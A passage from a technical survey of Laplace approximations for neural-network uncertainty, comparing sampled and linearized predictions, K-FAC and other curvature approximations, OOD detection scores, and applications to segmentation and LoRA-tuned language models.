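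$$k(x,x) - k_N(x)^\top \left(K_{NN} + \Lambda^{-1}\right)^{-1} k_N(x),$$

where $k_N(x)$ compares $x$ with each training input, $K_{NN}$ compares the training inputs with each other, and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The variance starts at its value under the prior, and the training examples reduce it to the extent that they resemble $x$. In the two-weight model with $\tau = 1$, the input $(0,1)$ has $k = 0$ with every training input, so nothing is subtracted and the variance stays at 1. At $(1,0)$ the 100 examples subtract 100/101.

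### Why sampling underfits

Sampling with a covariance from the GGN often underfits, meaning that the averaged predictions no longer fit even the training data. This happens even though sampling uses the real network and so looks like the more faithful method.

A network with two weights in sequence, $f = w_1 w_2 x$, shows the problem. If we train it on 100 examples at $x = 1$, all with the label 1.01, and set the prior precision to 1, $E$ has a minimum at $\hat w = (1, 1)$. The output there is 1 rather than 1.01 because of weight decay. The GGN has curvature 200 along $(1,1)$ and 0 along $(1,-1)$, so along this flat direction the Gaussian has the prior's standard deviation of 1.

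Moving a distance $s$ in that direction changes the weights to $1 + s/\sqrt{2}$ and $1 - s/\sqrt{2}$, and the output at $x = 1$ to $1 - s^2/2$. A typical move of $s = 1$ halves the output. The prediction averaged over samples is about 0.5, and roughly one sample in six gives a negative output, although all 100 labels were 1.01. The variance of the sampled outputs is about 0.5, so this familiar input appears highly uncertain. In the linearized model, moves along $(1,-1)$ do not change the output. The mean stays at 1 and the variance is 0.01.

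The weights that fit the data lie on a curve, $w_1 w_2 \approx 1$, and the flat direction is only the tangent to this curve. At $s = 1$ the true loss $E$ has risen by 13.5, but the Gaussian implies a rise of only 0.5. Using the full Hessian would halve the average drop in the output, because its precision along the flat direction is 2, including the prior. In a large network, with millions of flat directions, small errors of this kind can add up.

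Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) argue in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* that the mistake is combining two different models. The GGN is the exact Hessian of the linearized network, so a Gaussian built from it describes which weights are plausible for that network. Predictions should therefore come from the linearized network as well. In the example, the Gaussian is the linearized network's exact posterior but a poor approximation to the original network's posterior.

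Their example is a classifier with the logit $5\tanh(wx + b)$, trained on three negative inputs of one class and three positive inputs of the other. A long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, showed that nearly all plausible slopes $w$ are positive. The Gaussian also covers negative slopes, which reverse the two classes, so the sampled predictions at $x = 3$ had one peak near the correct class and another near the wrong one. Linearized predictions from the same Gaussian had only the peak near the correct class.

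Immer and colleagues then compared the methods on image classifiers. All versions of the Laplace approximation used K-FAC, a compressed form of the curvature that the next section explains. For each method, they chose the prior precision that gave the highest likelihood on validation data and averaged the results over five training runs. The OOD score was the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. In the table, "narrowed Gaussian" is a 2018 variant by Ritter, Botev and Barber that adds terms to the precision, which shrinks the covariance.

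| ID data / OOD data | Prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST digits | Trained network alone | 91.4% | 0.017 | 86.4% |
| | Sampled | 84.4% | 0.411 | 94.5% |
| | Sampled, narrowed Gaussian | 91.2% | 0.024 | 94.7% |
| | Linearized | 92.3% | 0.012 | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Trained network alone | 80.9% | 0.066 | 79.2% |
| | Sampled | 21.7% | 0.095 | 68.9% |
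| | Sampled, narrowed Gaussian | 80.8% | 0.052 | 78.3% |
| | Linearized | 81.4% | 0.084 | 84.3% |

On CIFAR-10, sampling reduced accuracy from 81% to 22% (random guessing would get 10%). Linearization preserved accuracy and raised AUROC by five percentage points over the network alone. These networks were weak by current standards, so the gain might be different for a more accurate one.

On Fashion-MNIST, sampling reached an OOD detection AUROC of 94.5%, well above the 86.4% of the network alone, even though its probabilities were badly calibrated. This contradicts the paper's statement that sampling consistently gave the worst OOD detection.

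Linearization did not always do better than the trained network alone. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was higher than the network's. On eight small tabular data sets, linearization always gave the test labels a higher average log-likelihood than sampling did, but the trained network alone did better than both on five of them. So there is strong evidence that linearization repairs the damage done by sampling, but whether it improves on using no weight uncertainty depends on the task.

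### From Gaussian logits to class probabilities

In regression, the linearized outputs are the predictions, and adding the variance of the label noise to their variance gives the predictive distribution. Classification requires another step to convert the Gaussian over logits into probabilities.

Take a binary classifier with a single logit $a$ and the class probability $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$. If $a$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the predictive probability is the average of $\sigma(a)$ over this Gaussian, which has no closed form. The probit approximation, usually credited to a 1990 paper by Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen, replaces $\sigma(a)$ with $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\; a)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and the factor $\sqrt{\pi/8}$ gives the two curves the same slope at zero. The average of $\Phi$ over a Gaussian does have a closed form,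 and converting the result back gives

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

With a mean logit of 4 and a variance of 0, the probability is $\sigma(4)$, or 98.2%. With a variance of 20, the denominator is $\sqrt{1 + 7.85} = 2.98$, so the effective logit is 1.34 and the probability is 79.3%, close to the 79.7% given by numerical integration. Greater variance moves the probability towards 50% but never past it, so in the binary case the predicted class does not change. How far confidence falls for inputs far from the training data depends on how fast the variance grows compared with the mean.

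For several classes, a common extension divides each logit's mean by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v_c/8}$, where $v_c$ is that logit's variance, and then applies softmax. This ignores correlations between the logits and can give wrong probabilities when their variances differ. Suppose two logits have means 4 and 0 and variances 20 and 0. The first class then gets a probability of 79%. Adding 10 to both means should not change this, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. However, the scaled logits become 4.7 and 10, and the probability of the first class drops to 0.5%. Variances this unequal are an extreme case. Drawing a few thousand logit vectors from the Gaussian and averaging their softmax outputs avoids the problem, and it takes little compute because the network does not have to run again.

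### Which number to threshold

The predictive distribution still has to be reduced to a score. Gillis and Trappenberg treat this choice as largely separate from the choice of method, since any method that produces samples can supply any measure computed from samples. Let $p_s$ be the class probabilities from sample $s$, drawn by either route, and $\bar p$ their average. The usual scores are:

- Predictive entropy, $-\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$, which is highest when the average probabilities are equal.
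- Maximum probability, $\max_c \bar p_c$, where a low value indicates an OOD input. This is MSP applied to the averaged probabilities.
- Mutual information, which is the entropy of $\bar p$ minus the average entropy of the individual $p_s$. It is zero if all samples agree.
- Output variance, either of the logits, from the diagonal of $J \Sigma J^\top$, or of the probabilities $p_s$.

Predictive entropy and maximum probability depend only on the average prediction, so they mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information and output variance measure only how much the predictions from different weight samples disagree.

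Consider a classifier trained to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. Many people write the two alike, so the training set contains plenty of ambiguous examples with both labels. For such a digit, the mean logit might be 0 with a variance of 0.01. A picture of a shoe, which resembles nothing in the training set, might get the mean logit of 4 and variance of 20 from above. Numerical integration then gives these scores:

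| Score | Ambiguous digit (ID) | Shoe (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 50% | 80% |
| Predictive entropy, in bits | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| Logit variance | 0.01 | 20 |

Any threshold on entropy or maximum probability that flags the shoe also flags the digit, but mutual information and logit variance rank the two inputs correctly.

For binary labels, one can also split the total variance $\bar p(1 - \bar p)$ into the average of $p_s(1 - p_s)$, which is aleatoric, and the variance of $p_s$, which is epistemic. Immer and colleagues did this for the linearized predictions of a small network on two-dimensional data. As one would hope, the aleatoric part was largest along the class boundary, and the epistemic part was largest away from the data.

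Measures of disagreement also have weaknesses. If the shoe had a mean logit of 20 with the same variance of 20, nearly every sample would assign more than 99% probability to the same class, so the mutual information would be close to zero even though the logit variance would still be 20. But logit variance can include changes that add the same amount to every logit, which don't affect the softmax probabilities.

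Including aleatoric uncertainty in the entropy can improve detection if the ID test set contains few ambiguous images and the network tends to be less confident on OOD images even without weight uncertainty. A good AUROC for predictive entropy is therefore weak evidence that the weight uncertainty is informative. A fairer test compares it with the AUROC for the entropy of the trained network alone, as in the table above.

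### What each prediction costs

Sampling takes one forward pass per sample, so 20 samples require 20 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. Each sample also needs a complete new set of weights, although the same set can be used for a whole batch of inputs.

The Jacobian is the main computational burden of linearization. Standard software computes it with one backward pass per output, which means ten passes per image on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet-1K. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and ten outputs, the Jacobian of one image contains 110 million numbers, about 0.4 gigabytes in the usual 32-bit format. A thousand outputs would take 44 gigabytes, so an implementation has to process the rows in groups. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ requires further computation, and the amount depends on how the covariance is stored. Inverting a full matrix over $P$ weights takes on the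 order of $P^3$ operations, which Immer and colleagues consider feasible only up to around 10,000 weights.

The number of outputs matters less if one needs only samples. For a sampled change $d$ in the weights, forward-mode differentiation gives the product $J(x)\,d$ with about as much computation as a few forward passes, however many outputs there are. This gives a sample of the linearized outputs without computing the full Jacobian.

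The version of the linearized model that compares inputs with training examples replaces the $P \times P$ matrix with one whose size depends on the number of examples. Immer and colleagues kept 3,200 training images for this version. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 82.0%, compared with 84.3% for the weight-based version, but its calibration error was much lower, at 0.017 instead of 0.084. Even with 50 images, it had better calibration and likelihood than the trained network alone.

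### Approximating the prediction directly

Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, apply Laplace's method to the predictive distribution itself, without first building a Gaussian over weights and then averaging over it. By Bayes' rule, the predictive density is a ratio of two integrals:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \frac{\int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw}{\int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw}.$$

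The denominator is the evidence for the training set, and the numerator is the evidence for the training set with the test input and a candidate label $y$ added. Laplace's method can approximate both.

The procedure, SSLA, first trains the network as usual and takes its prediction $\hat y$ at the test input. It then adds the pair $(x, \hat y)$ to the training data and trains again, which moves the weights from $\hat w$ to $\tilde w$. Let $A$ be the curvature of $E$ at $\hat w$, and $\tilde A$ the curvature at $\tilde w$ with the new example included. The approximation is

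$$\log p(\hat y \mid x, D) \approx \log p(\hat y \mid x, \tilde w) - \left[E(\tilde w) - E(\hat w)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{|\tilde A|}{|A|},$$

where $E$ refers to the original training data. To obtain the whole distribution, one repeats the calculation for labels near $\hat y$. The last term penalises an input whose label would add a lot of curvature, which means that the existing data had left the relevant weights loose.

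Retraining for every test input is impractical for a large network. A faster version, ASSLA, keeps the weights at $\hat w$ and updates only the curvature. Rodemann and colleagues prove that the difference between the retrained and original weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The proof assumes that the training objective has no flat directions, but large networks have millions of them unless the prior adds curvature in those directions.

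For regression with one output and a noise variance of 1, the GGN turns ASSLA into a familiar formula. The ratio of the determinants equals $1 + J \Sigma J^\top$, so

$$\log p(y \mid x, D) \approx \log p(y \mid x, \hat w) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top\right).$$

At $y = \hat y$, this is the correct peak height for the linearized prediction. Using this height as an OOD score would rank inputs exactly as the linearized variance does. The formula fails away from the peak because it applies the same correction to every $y$. The distribution stays only as wide as the label noise, and rescaling the density to integrate to 1 removes the weight uncertainty.

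A benchmark in the paper, on a noisy sine curve, fits this analysis. SSLA and the exact Laplace prediction both had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.307, and their 95% intervals both contained 92% of the labels. ASSLA scored 0.316 and 91%, the same as a model with no weight uncertainty. Rodemann and colleagues interpret both SSLA and ASSLA as agreeing with the Laplace approximation, but these results support that only for SSLA.

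ASSLA can behave differently when the network predicts the noise level as well as the mean, because the added curvature then depends on $y$. In a simulated problem of this kind, the 95% intervals contained 100% of the test labels with the standard Laplace approximation, 88% to 92% with SSLA, and 76% with ASSLA. These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests a test set of only 25 points.

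On eight real regression data sets, ASSLA had a better likelihood than the standard Laplace approximation on seven. The standard method was a weak baseline on those seven, because its 50% intervals were too wide and contained at least 87% of the labels. On the eighth, a set of blood tests related to liver disorders, the 95% intervals contained 91% of the labels for the standard method, 74% for SSLA and only 49% for ASSLA.

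All of these experiments are on regression, and none of the reported results measures OOD detection. Rodemann and colleagues recommend running a separate OOD detector alongside the method, because the method's likelihoods may be unreliable when the data shift.

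## Making the curvature matrix small enough to use

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its curvature matrix has about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Storing them at 4 bytes each would take about 480 terabytes, or half that if we use the matrix's symmetry. Inverting the matrix would take about $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or about five months on a processor that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second.

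Practical versions of the Laplace approximation keep the curvature matrix manageable by either imposing a simple structure on it or leaving most weights out of the Gaussian. How they treat flat directions is important for OOD detection, because an approximation can reproduce the large curvatures accurately and still treat a flat direction as well determined. An input that depends on that direction then looks in-distribution.

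### A single number for each weight

The diagonal approximation keeps the diagonal entries $G_{ii}$ and sets all others to zero. For the ResNet-18 this leaves 11 million numbers, or 44 megabytes, and the variance of each weight is $1/(G_{ii} + \tau)$. The diagonal shows how strongly the training outputs depend on each weight alone, but not whether a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another.

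Take the linear model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ again, but train it on 100 copies of $(1,1)$. The data determine the sum of the weights and leave their difference free:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 100 \\ 100 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, the exact covariance gives the output a variance of 0.01 at the familiar input $(1,1)$ and 2 at the unfamiliar input $(1,-1)$. The diagonal approximation gives 0.02 at both, so a detector based on it could not distinguish them. Something similar can happen in a real network if two features always occur together in the training images but appear separately in later ones.

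*A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) was the first paper to point out the diagonal version's weakness for weights with high covariance, according to *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021). Earlier work had used the diagonal version to train a network on several tasks in sequence while protecting the weights that mattered for previous tasks.

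The survey also describes L2M, which builds the approximation from the squared gradients that some optimisers already track during training. This adds almost no computation, but these gradients use the labels in the data set, whereas the Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the network's predictions. If a network fits its training set perfectly, the gradients for the true labels approach zero, and every weight looks undetermined.

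### K-FAC: two small matrices for each layer

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps the relations between weights in the same layer. It relies on a property of linear layers. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $s = Wa$. Changing the weight $W_{ij}$ affects only $s_i$, at the rate $a_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial s_i}\, a_j.$$

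Let $B_n$ be the matrix of derivatives $\partial f_c / \partial s_i$ at training example $n$, and define

$$Q_n = a_n a_n^\top, \qquad R_n = B_n^\top \Lambda_n B_n.$$

The first matrix depends only on what enters the layer, and the second only on how the loss responds to what leaves it. Substituting the derivative into the GGN shows that example $n$ contributes $(Q_n)_{jl}\,(R_n)_{ik}$ to the entry linking $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$. A matrix with this pattern of entries is a Kronecker product, written $Q_n \otimes R_n$. The layer's block of the GGN is the sum of these products over the training set, and K-FAC approximates it by

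$$\sum_n Q_n \otimes R_n \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N} \Big(\sum_n Q_n\Big) \otimes \Big(\sum_n R_n\Big).$$

*A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2024) describes this step as replacing a sum of Kronecker products with a Kronecker product of sums. The replacement is exact for a single training example, as *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) notes. It is also exact if either $Q_n$ or $R_n$ is the same for every example.

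A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Its full curvature block has $6.9 \times 10^{10}$ entries and takes 275 gigabytes. The two K-FAC factors are 512 × 512 matrices with 524,288 entries in total, which take about 2 megabytes, twice as much as the diagonal. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so inverting the two factors takes about $3 \times 10^8$ operations, compared with $2 \times 10^{16}$ for the full block.

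Splitting the sum loses the information about which layer inputs occurred together with which responses. The network

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$$

computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ with two hidden units, and its first layer has the weights $W_{11} = W_{22} = 1$ and $W_{12} = W_{21} = -1$. Suppose that it was trained on 100 copies of $(1,0)$ and 100 copies of $(0,1)$. On $(1,0)$ only the first unit is active, and on $(0,1)$ only the second. The data therefore constrain $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$, with a curvature of 100 each, and leave $W_{12}$ and $W_{21}$ free. K-FAC records that both inputs occurred and that both units were active, but not the pairing, and assigns all four weights a curvature of 50.

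At the input $(1, \tfrac{1}{2})$, the output depends on the free weight $W_{12}$. With $\tau = 1$ and the second layer held fixed, the exact GGN gives a variance of 0.26 at this input, 26 times the value at $(1,0)$. K-FAC gives 0.025 at this input and 0.020 at $(1,0)$. The diagonal approximation is exact in this example, while K-FAC is exact in the linear model trained on $(1,1)$. K-FAC is usually the better approximation, but it does not include the diagonal approximation as a special case.

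One refinement keeps the eigenvectors of the K-FAC matrix and uses the data to measure the curvature along each one. In this example, it recovers the correct values of 100 and 0 when the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes.

K-FAC also leaves out all interactions between layers. In the previous section's network $f = w_1 w_2 x$, each layer has one weight, and the flat direction $(1,-1)$ exists only because a change in one layer can compensate for a change in the other. K-FAC gives this direction a precision of 101 instead of 1. This error happens to reduce the underfitting of sampled predictions, because the variance of the sampled outputs at $x = 1$ falls from about 0.5 to 0.02. The reduction may not be enough in larger networks. Immer and colleagues used K-FAC, and sampling still reduced their CIFAR-10 accuracy to 22%.

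### Adding the prior to K-FAC

A further error can enter with the prior. The sum of a Kronecker product and $\tau I$ is generally not a Kronecker product, so the simple inverse no longer applies. The surrogate-model paper describes a shortcut that adds part of the prior to each factor. With the factor $1/N$ absorbed into $Q$ or $R$, the shortcut's precision matrix is

$$(Q + \sqrt{\tau} I) \otimes (R + \sqrt{\tau} I) = Q \otimes R + \tau I + \sqrt{\tau}\,(Q \otimes I + I \otimes R).$$

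The last term should not be there. It is never negative, so it can only reduce the uncertainty, and it does the most harm in flat directions. If $Q$ has an eigenvalue of 100 and $R$ has one of 0, the data do not constrain the combined direction. With $\tau = 1$ its precision should be 1, but the shortcut makes it 101. Ritter and colleagues used this shortcut to obtain the narrowed Gaussian in the previous section's comparison, where the narrowing prevented sampling from ruining the accuracy.

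One can avoid the error because the eigenvalues of $Q \otimes R$ are the products of the eigenvalues of $Q$ and $R$. Decomposing the two small matrices, multiplying their eigenvalues in pairs, and adding $\tau$ to each product gives the exact inverse of $Q \otimes R + \tau I$ without forming the large matrix.

### How K-FAC brought the method to deep networks

K-FAC was developed for optimisation, where approximate curvature helps to choose better training steps. In 2018, Ritter and colleagues used it for the Laplace approximation, which had fallen out of favour because the Hessian required too much computation as networks grew. Antorán and colleagues describe the 2018 paper as the first to reverse that trend. Ritter and colleagues emphasised that practitioners could apply the method to models already in production without changing the training procedure. They reported better uncertainty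 estimates on OOD data and greater robustness to simple adversarial attacks than with a diagonal Laplace approximation or dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off units at test time. They also reported applying it successfully to a convolutional network that was state of the art at the time.

Convolutional layers need larger factors. A 3 × 3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels combines nine neighbouring positions, so its input vector has 4,608 entries and its factor $Q$ has 21 million. For a whole ResNet-18, the K-FAC factors contain about 94 million numbers, more than eight times the number of weights in the network, but they take up only 0.4 gigabytes. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* later used K-FAC to apply the linearized Laplace approximation to a larger network, a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights.

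### Last-layer Laplace

Treating only the final linear layer as uncertain takes less memory and computation. The earlier layers act as a fixed function that turns each input into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, and the outputs are $f(x) = W\phi(x)$. The ResNet-18 has 512 features, so for ten classes its final layer has 5,120 weights, not counting biases. Their full curvature matrix has 26 million entries and takes up 105 megabytes. With a thousand classes and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the full matrix would take up 17 terabytes, which is again too large, but K-FAC reduces it to 21 megabytes.

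Using only the last layer's weights also simplifies the method, because the outputs are linear in those weights. The GGN for these weights therefore equals the Hessian, and the linearized network is the network itself, so sampling and linearization give the same distribution over logits. The Jacobian consists of the features, which an ordinary forward pass already computes, so it needs no backward passes. According to the history reviewed by Antorán and colleagues, the finding that the last layer alone can give reliable uncertainty estimates dates to 2020.

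However, last-layer Laplace ignores all uncertainty about the features. One example is the network $f(x) = c \cdot \mathrm{relu}(a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2)$, with weights $(a_1, a_2, c) = (1, 0, 1)$ and 100 training inputs at $(1,0)$. The feature is 1 at both $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so last-layer Laplace with $\tau = 1$ gives both inputs a variance of 0.0099. Including the first layer would add 1 to the variance at $(1,1)$, because the training data do not constrain $a_2$. Last-layer Laplace can thus flag an unfamiliar image only if the earlier layers map it to unusual features.

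### A chosen subset of weights

The uncertain weights can come from any layer, not just the last. One can choose, say, 10,000 weights from the whole network, fix the rest at their trained values, and compute a full covariance matrix for the chosen ones. This matrix has 100 million entries, which take up 0.4 gigabytes, and it captures all correlations between the chosen weights, including those in different layers. The fixed weights contribute nothing to the predicted variance.

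A common rule chooses the weights with the largest variances. Computing these exactly would require inverting the full matrix, so in practice they are estimated with a diagonal approximation. In the two-weight model trained on $(1,0)$, the rule picks the undetermined weight, $w_2$. The prediction's variance is then 1 at the unfamiliar input $(0,1)$ and 0 at $(1,0)$, as a detector needs. But in the model trained on $(1,1)$, the diagonal approximation makes both weights appear well determined. If a large network contained such a pair, the rule would skip it and choose weights with larger estimated variances.

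### Active subspaces: only the steepest directions

One can also choose directions that combine many weights, rather than individual weights. In the method described earlier, Edeling and Coveney divide the loss by the number of training examples and keep only the directions in which the GGN has its largest eigenvalues. They call the space of these directions the active subspace.

The Lanczos algorithm, a standard iterative method, estimates the largest eigenvalues of $G$ and their eigenvectors using only products $Gv$, so the full matrix is never formed. Computing $Gv$ for a vector $v$ requires one forward-mode pass to compute $J_n v$ for each example, a multiplication by $\Lambda_n$, and one backward pass. To find $d$ directions, Edeling and Coveney used $d + 10$ basis vectors. They checked that the results agreed with those from the explicit matrix on a network with 2,701 weights, which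 was small enough to compute $G$ in full.

Dividing the loss by the number of examples kept the subspace small as the data grew. In a one-dimensional regression problem, two directions were still enough for the intervals to cover the held-out data when the training set grew from 50 to 1,000 examples. With the usual summed loss, the number of directions needed rose from 31 to 43. The method was also tested on a network with about a million weights, trained to predict concrete strength from eight features of the mixture. With the averaged loss, three directions gave 90% intervals that contained at least 90% of the held-out data. With the summed loss, even 50 directions gave intervals that contained only about 60%.

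These experiments test intervals on familiar data. For OOD detection, the method has the drawback explained earlier, that directions outside the subspace get a variance of zero. The same eigenvectors could serve a detector if the other directions kept the prior variance instead. With eigenvalues $g_i$ of the summed-loss GGN and eigenvectors $p_i$, the covariance would then be

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(I - \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{g_i}{g_i + \tau}\, p_i p_i^\top\Big).$$

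In the two-weight model trained on $(1,0)$, with one direction and $\tau = 1$, this formula gives the correct variances of 0.0099 at $(1,0)$ and 1 at $(0,1)$. Without the prior variance in the flat direction, the unfamiliar input $(0,1)$ would get the lower variance. Detectors based on sketching, which compresses matrices with random projections, keep the flat directions for this reason.

In the concrete network, the 1,000 most influential weights, 0.1% of the total, accounted for about 95% of the curvature in the chosen subspace. So a small subset of weights may be enough to describe what the data determined. But this subset is the less useful one for detection because it leaves out the weights the data did not determine.

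For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the options compare as follows:

| Approximation | Numbers stored | Memory | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 480 TB | All kept |
| K-FAC | 94 million | 0.4 GB | Approximate within layers, lost between them |
| Diagonal | 11 million | 44 MB | Lost if they combine several weights |
| Last layer, full covariance | 26 million | 0.1 GB | Kept in the last layer only |
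| 10,000 chosen weights | 100 million | 0.4 GB | Kept among the chosen weights |
| 50 steepest directions | 550 million | 2.2 GB | Lost, unless they keep the prior variance |

### Image segmentation: one output for every pixel

Segmentation networks label every pixel of an image, for example as tumour or healthy tissue, so the number of outputs becomes a problem as well as the number of weights. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 outputs, and a matrix linking all pairs of them has 4.3 billion entries. The standard algorithm for the diagonal of the GGN needs computation proportional to the square of the number of pixels, which is already impractical at 64 × 64 pixels.

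*Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zepf, Wanna et al., 2023) adapts the Laplace approximation to image segmentation. Its networks are U-Nets, which compress an image and then expand it back to full size. Skip connections carry details from the early layers directly to the late ones.

A method from earlier work on autoencoders reduces the computation. The exact algorithm starts with the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs and propagates it back through the layers. If $M$ is the curvature matrix at a layer's output and $J$ is the Jacobian of that output with respect to the layer's input, the matrix at the input is $J^\top M J$. The fast version keeps only the diagonal after each step, so it stores one number per activation, and the computation grows linearly with the number of pixels.

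Zepf and colleagues had to extend this to skip connections. A skip connection passes on both the result of a block, $g(x)$, and the block's input, $x$. Its Jacobian is therefore the block's own Jacobian $J_g$ stacked on top of an identity matrix. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the diagonal curvature matrices for the two parts, the result at the input is

$$\mathrm{diag}(J_g^\top M_1 J_g) + M_2.$$

The code applies the same rule recursively when one skip connection lies inside another. The reply to the conference reviewers describes this extension as the paper's contribution to the Laplace method, since the fast approximation already existed.

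The fast method keeps only the diagonal at each layer, which can distort the curvature at earlier layers. Suppose an activation $h$ feeds two units, $u_1 = h$ and $u_2 = -h$, and the output is $u_1 + u_2$. The two contributions cancel, so the true curvature with respect to $h$ is zero, but with squared error the fast method gives 2. If both units equal $h$, the true value is 4 and the fast method again gives 2. Zepf and colleagues call the approximation trace-preserving. Taking the diagonal does preserve the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) at that layer, but it can change the trace at earlier layers, as the example shows.

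The network also models aleatoric uncertainty. It predicts a Gaussian distribution over the logits of all pixels, with a covariance that can link different pixels, so it can represent several plausible outlines of the same tumour. The Laplace approximation covers only the weights that produce the mean of this distribution, while the final layers that produce its covariance stay fixed. This simplifies the computation, because with zero variance the training loss reduces to binary cross-entropy, for which fast curvature code was available. At test time, the method samples weights from the Laplace approximation, and each sampled network predicts its own distribution over logits.

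Zepf and colleagues tested this on three medical data sets:

- ISIC19 contains photographs of skin lesions. The OOD images were 1,565 crops of healthy skin from the same collection, 723 pictures of healthy skin from social networks, and 1,570 smartphone photographs of lesions.
- BRATS contains brain scans with tumours. The OOD images were scans with artificial artefacts such as ghosting and spikes.
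- The prostate scans came from the QUBIQ 2021 challenge, with the same kinds of artefact.

The paper compared the Laplace approximation with ensembles and dropout, using the same U-Net throughout. Three scores measured epistemic uncertainty: mutual information, the variance of each pixel's predicted probability, and the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions of two sampled networks. The Laplace versions had the highest average AUROC across the data sets when combined with pixel variance or the divergence score. They also ranked first on the skin and prostate images but behind dropout on the brain scans. The paper plots these AUROC results without giving exact values.

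The paper does give counts of how many shifts raised the average divergence score by at least 5% or 10% compared with ID images. Zepf and colleagues had also used motion artefacts to augment the training images, so those scans count as ID. Without them, nine OOD sets remain:

| Weight uncertainty | Covariance of the logits | At least 5% higher | At least 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Low-rank | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
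| Laplace | Diagonal | 6 | 5 |
| Ensemble | Low-rank | 8 | 7 |
| Ensemble | Diagonal | 7 | 7 |
| Dropout | Low-rank | 5 | 5 |
| Dropout | Diagonal | 7 | 7 |

The best Laplace version is ahead of the best ensemble by one data set at either threshold, and the Laplace version with a diagonal covariance falls behind the ensemble. On both sets of medical scans, the best version also gave the motion-affected scans the wrong level of uncertainty. A 10% higher average doesn't guarantee good detection, because ID and OOD images can overlap almost completely if the scores vary widely from image to image. When a reviewer questioned the thresholds, Zepf and colleagues replied that they were meant to give an intuition and that statistical tests could provide more meaningful ones.

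Scores based on aleatoric or total uncertainty detected OOD images about as well as the epistemic ones. Zepf and colleagues took this as a sign that the method had not cleanly separated the two kinds of uncertainty. The similar results also make it hard to tell how much the curvature contributed to detection. The experiments do show that the Laplace approximation is feasible for networks with this many outputs, though Zepf and colleagues tested only U-Nets.

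### Language models

Language models have far more weights than image classifiers, but fine-tuning often trains only a small number of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. A matrix $W$ of size $d \times d$ becomes $W + UV$, where $U$ has $r$ columns and $V$ has $r$ rows. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, the frozen matrix has 16.8 million weights and the correction has 65,536.

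*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation only to the low-rank corrections learned during fine-tuning. Edeling and Coveney explain that the method chooses its prior precision by maximising the evidence, and that it improves calibration and the likelihood of the correct answers in fine-tuned models, which are often overconfident. Both measures assess how well the predicted probabilities match the outcomes, but they don't assess OOD detection. A method can improve them without assigning higher uncertainty to unfamiliar prompts than to familiar ones.

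Restricting the Gaussian to the corrections also changes what counts as unfamiliar. The curvature is computed from the fine-tuning examples, so a model fine-tuned on medical questions might be uncertain about a legal question even if its original training covered law thoroughly. Conversely, the method treats the original weights as certain, even those that the original training data barely constrained.

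K-FAC can take a lot of memory even when there are few trainable weights. The matrix $V$ takes an input of 4,096 numbers, so its input factor has 16.8 million entries, and the output factor of $U$ has just as many. Together they take up 134 megabytes for a correction with only 65,536 weights. For a model with 64 such corrections, the total is 8.6 gigabytes, so an implementation may need to compress the larger factors as well.

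LoRA also has flat directions that tell us nothing about unfamiliar inputs. Multiplying $U$ by an invertible $r \times r$ matrix and $V$ by its inverse leaves the product $UV$ unchanged. With $r = 8$, this creates up to 64 flat directions per correction. To first order, moving along them changes no output on any input, so they don't affect linearized predictions. Sampling, however, moves the weights along these directions in straight lines, which can change the product, as in the example with $w_1 w_2$.

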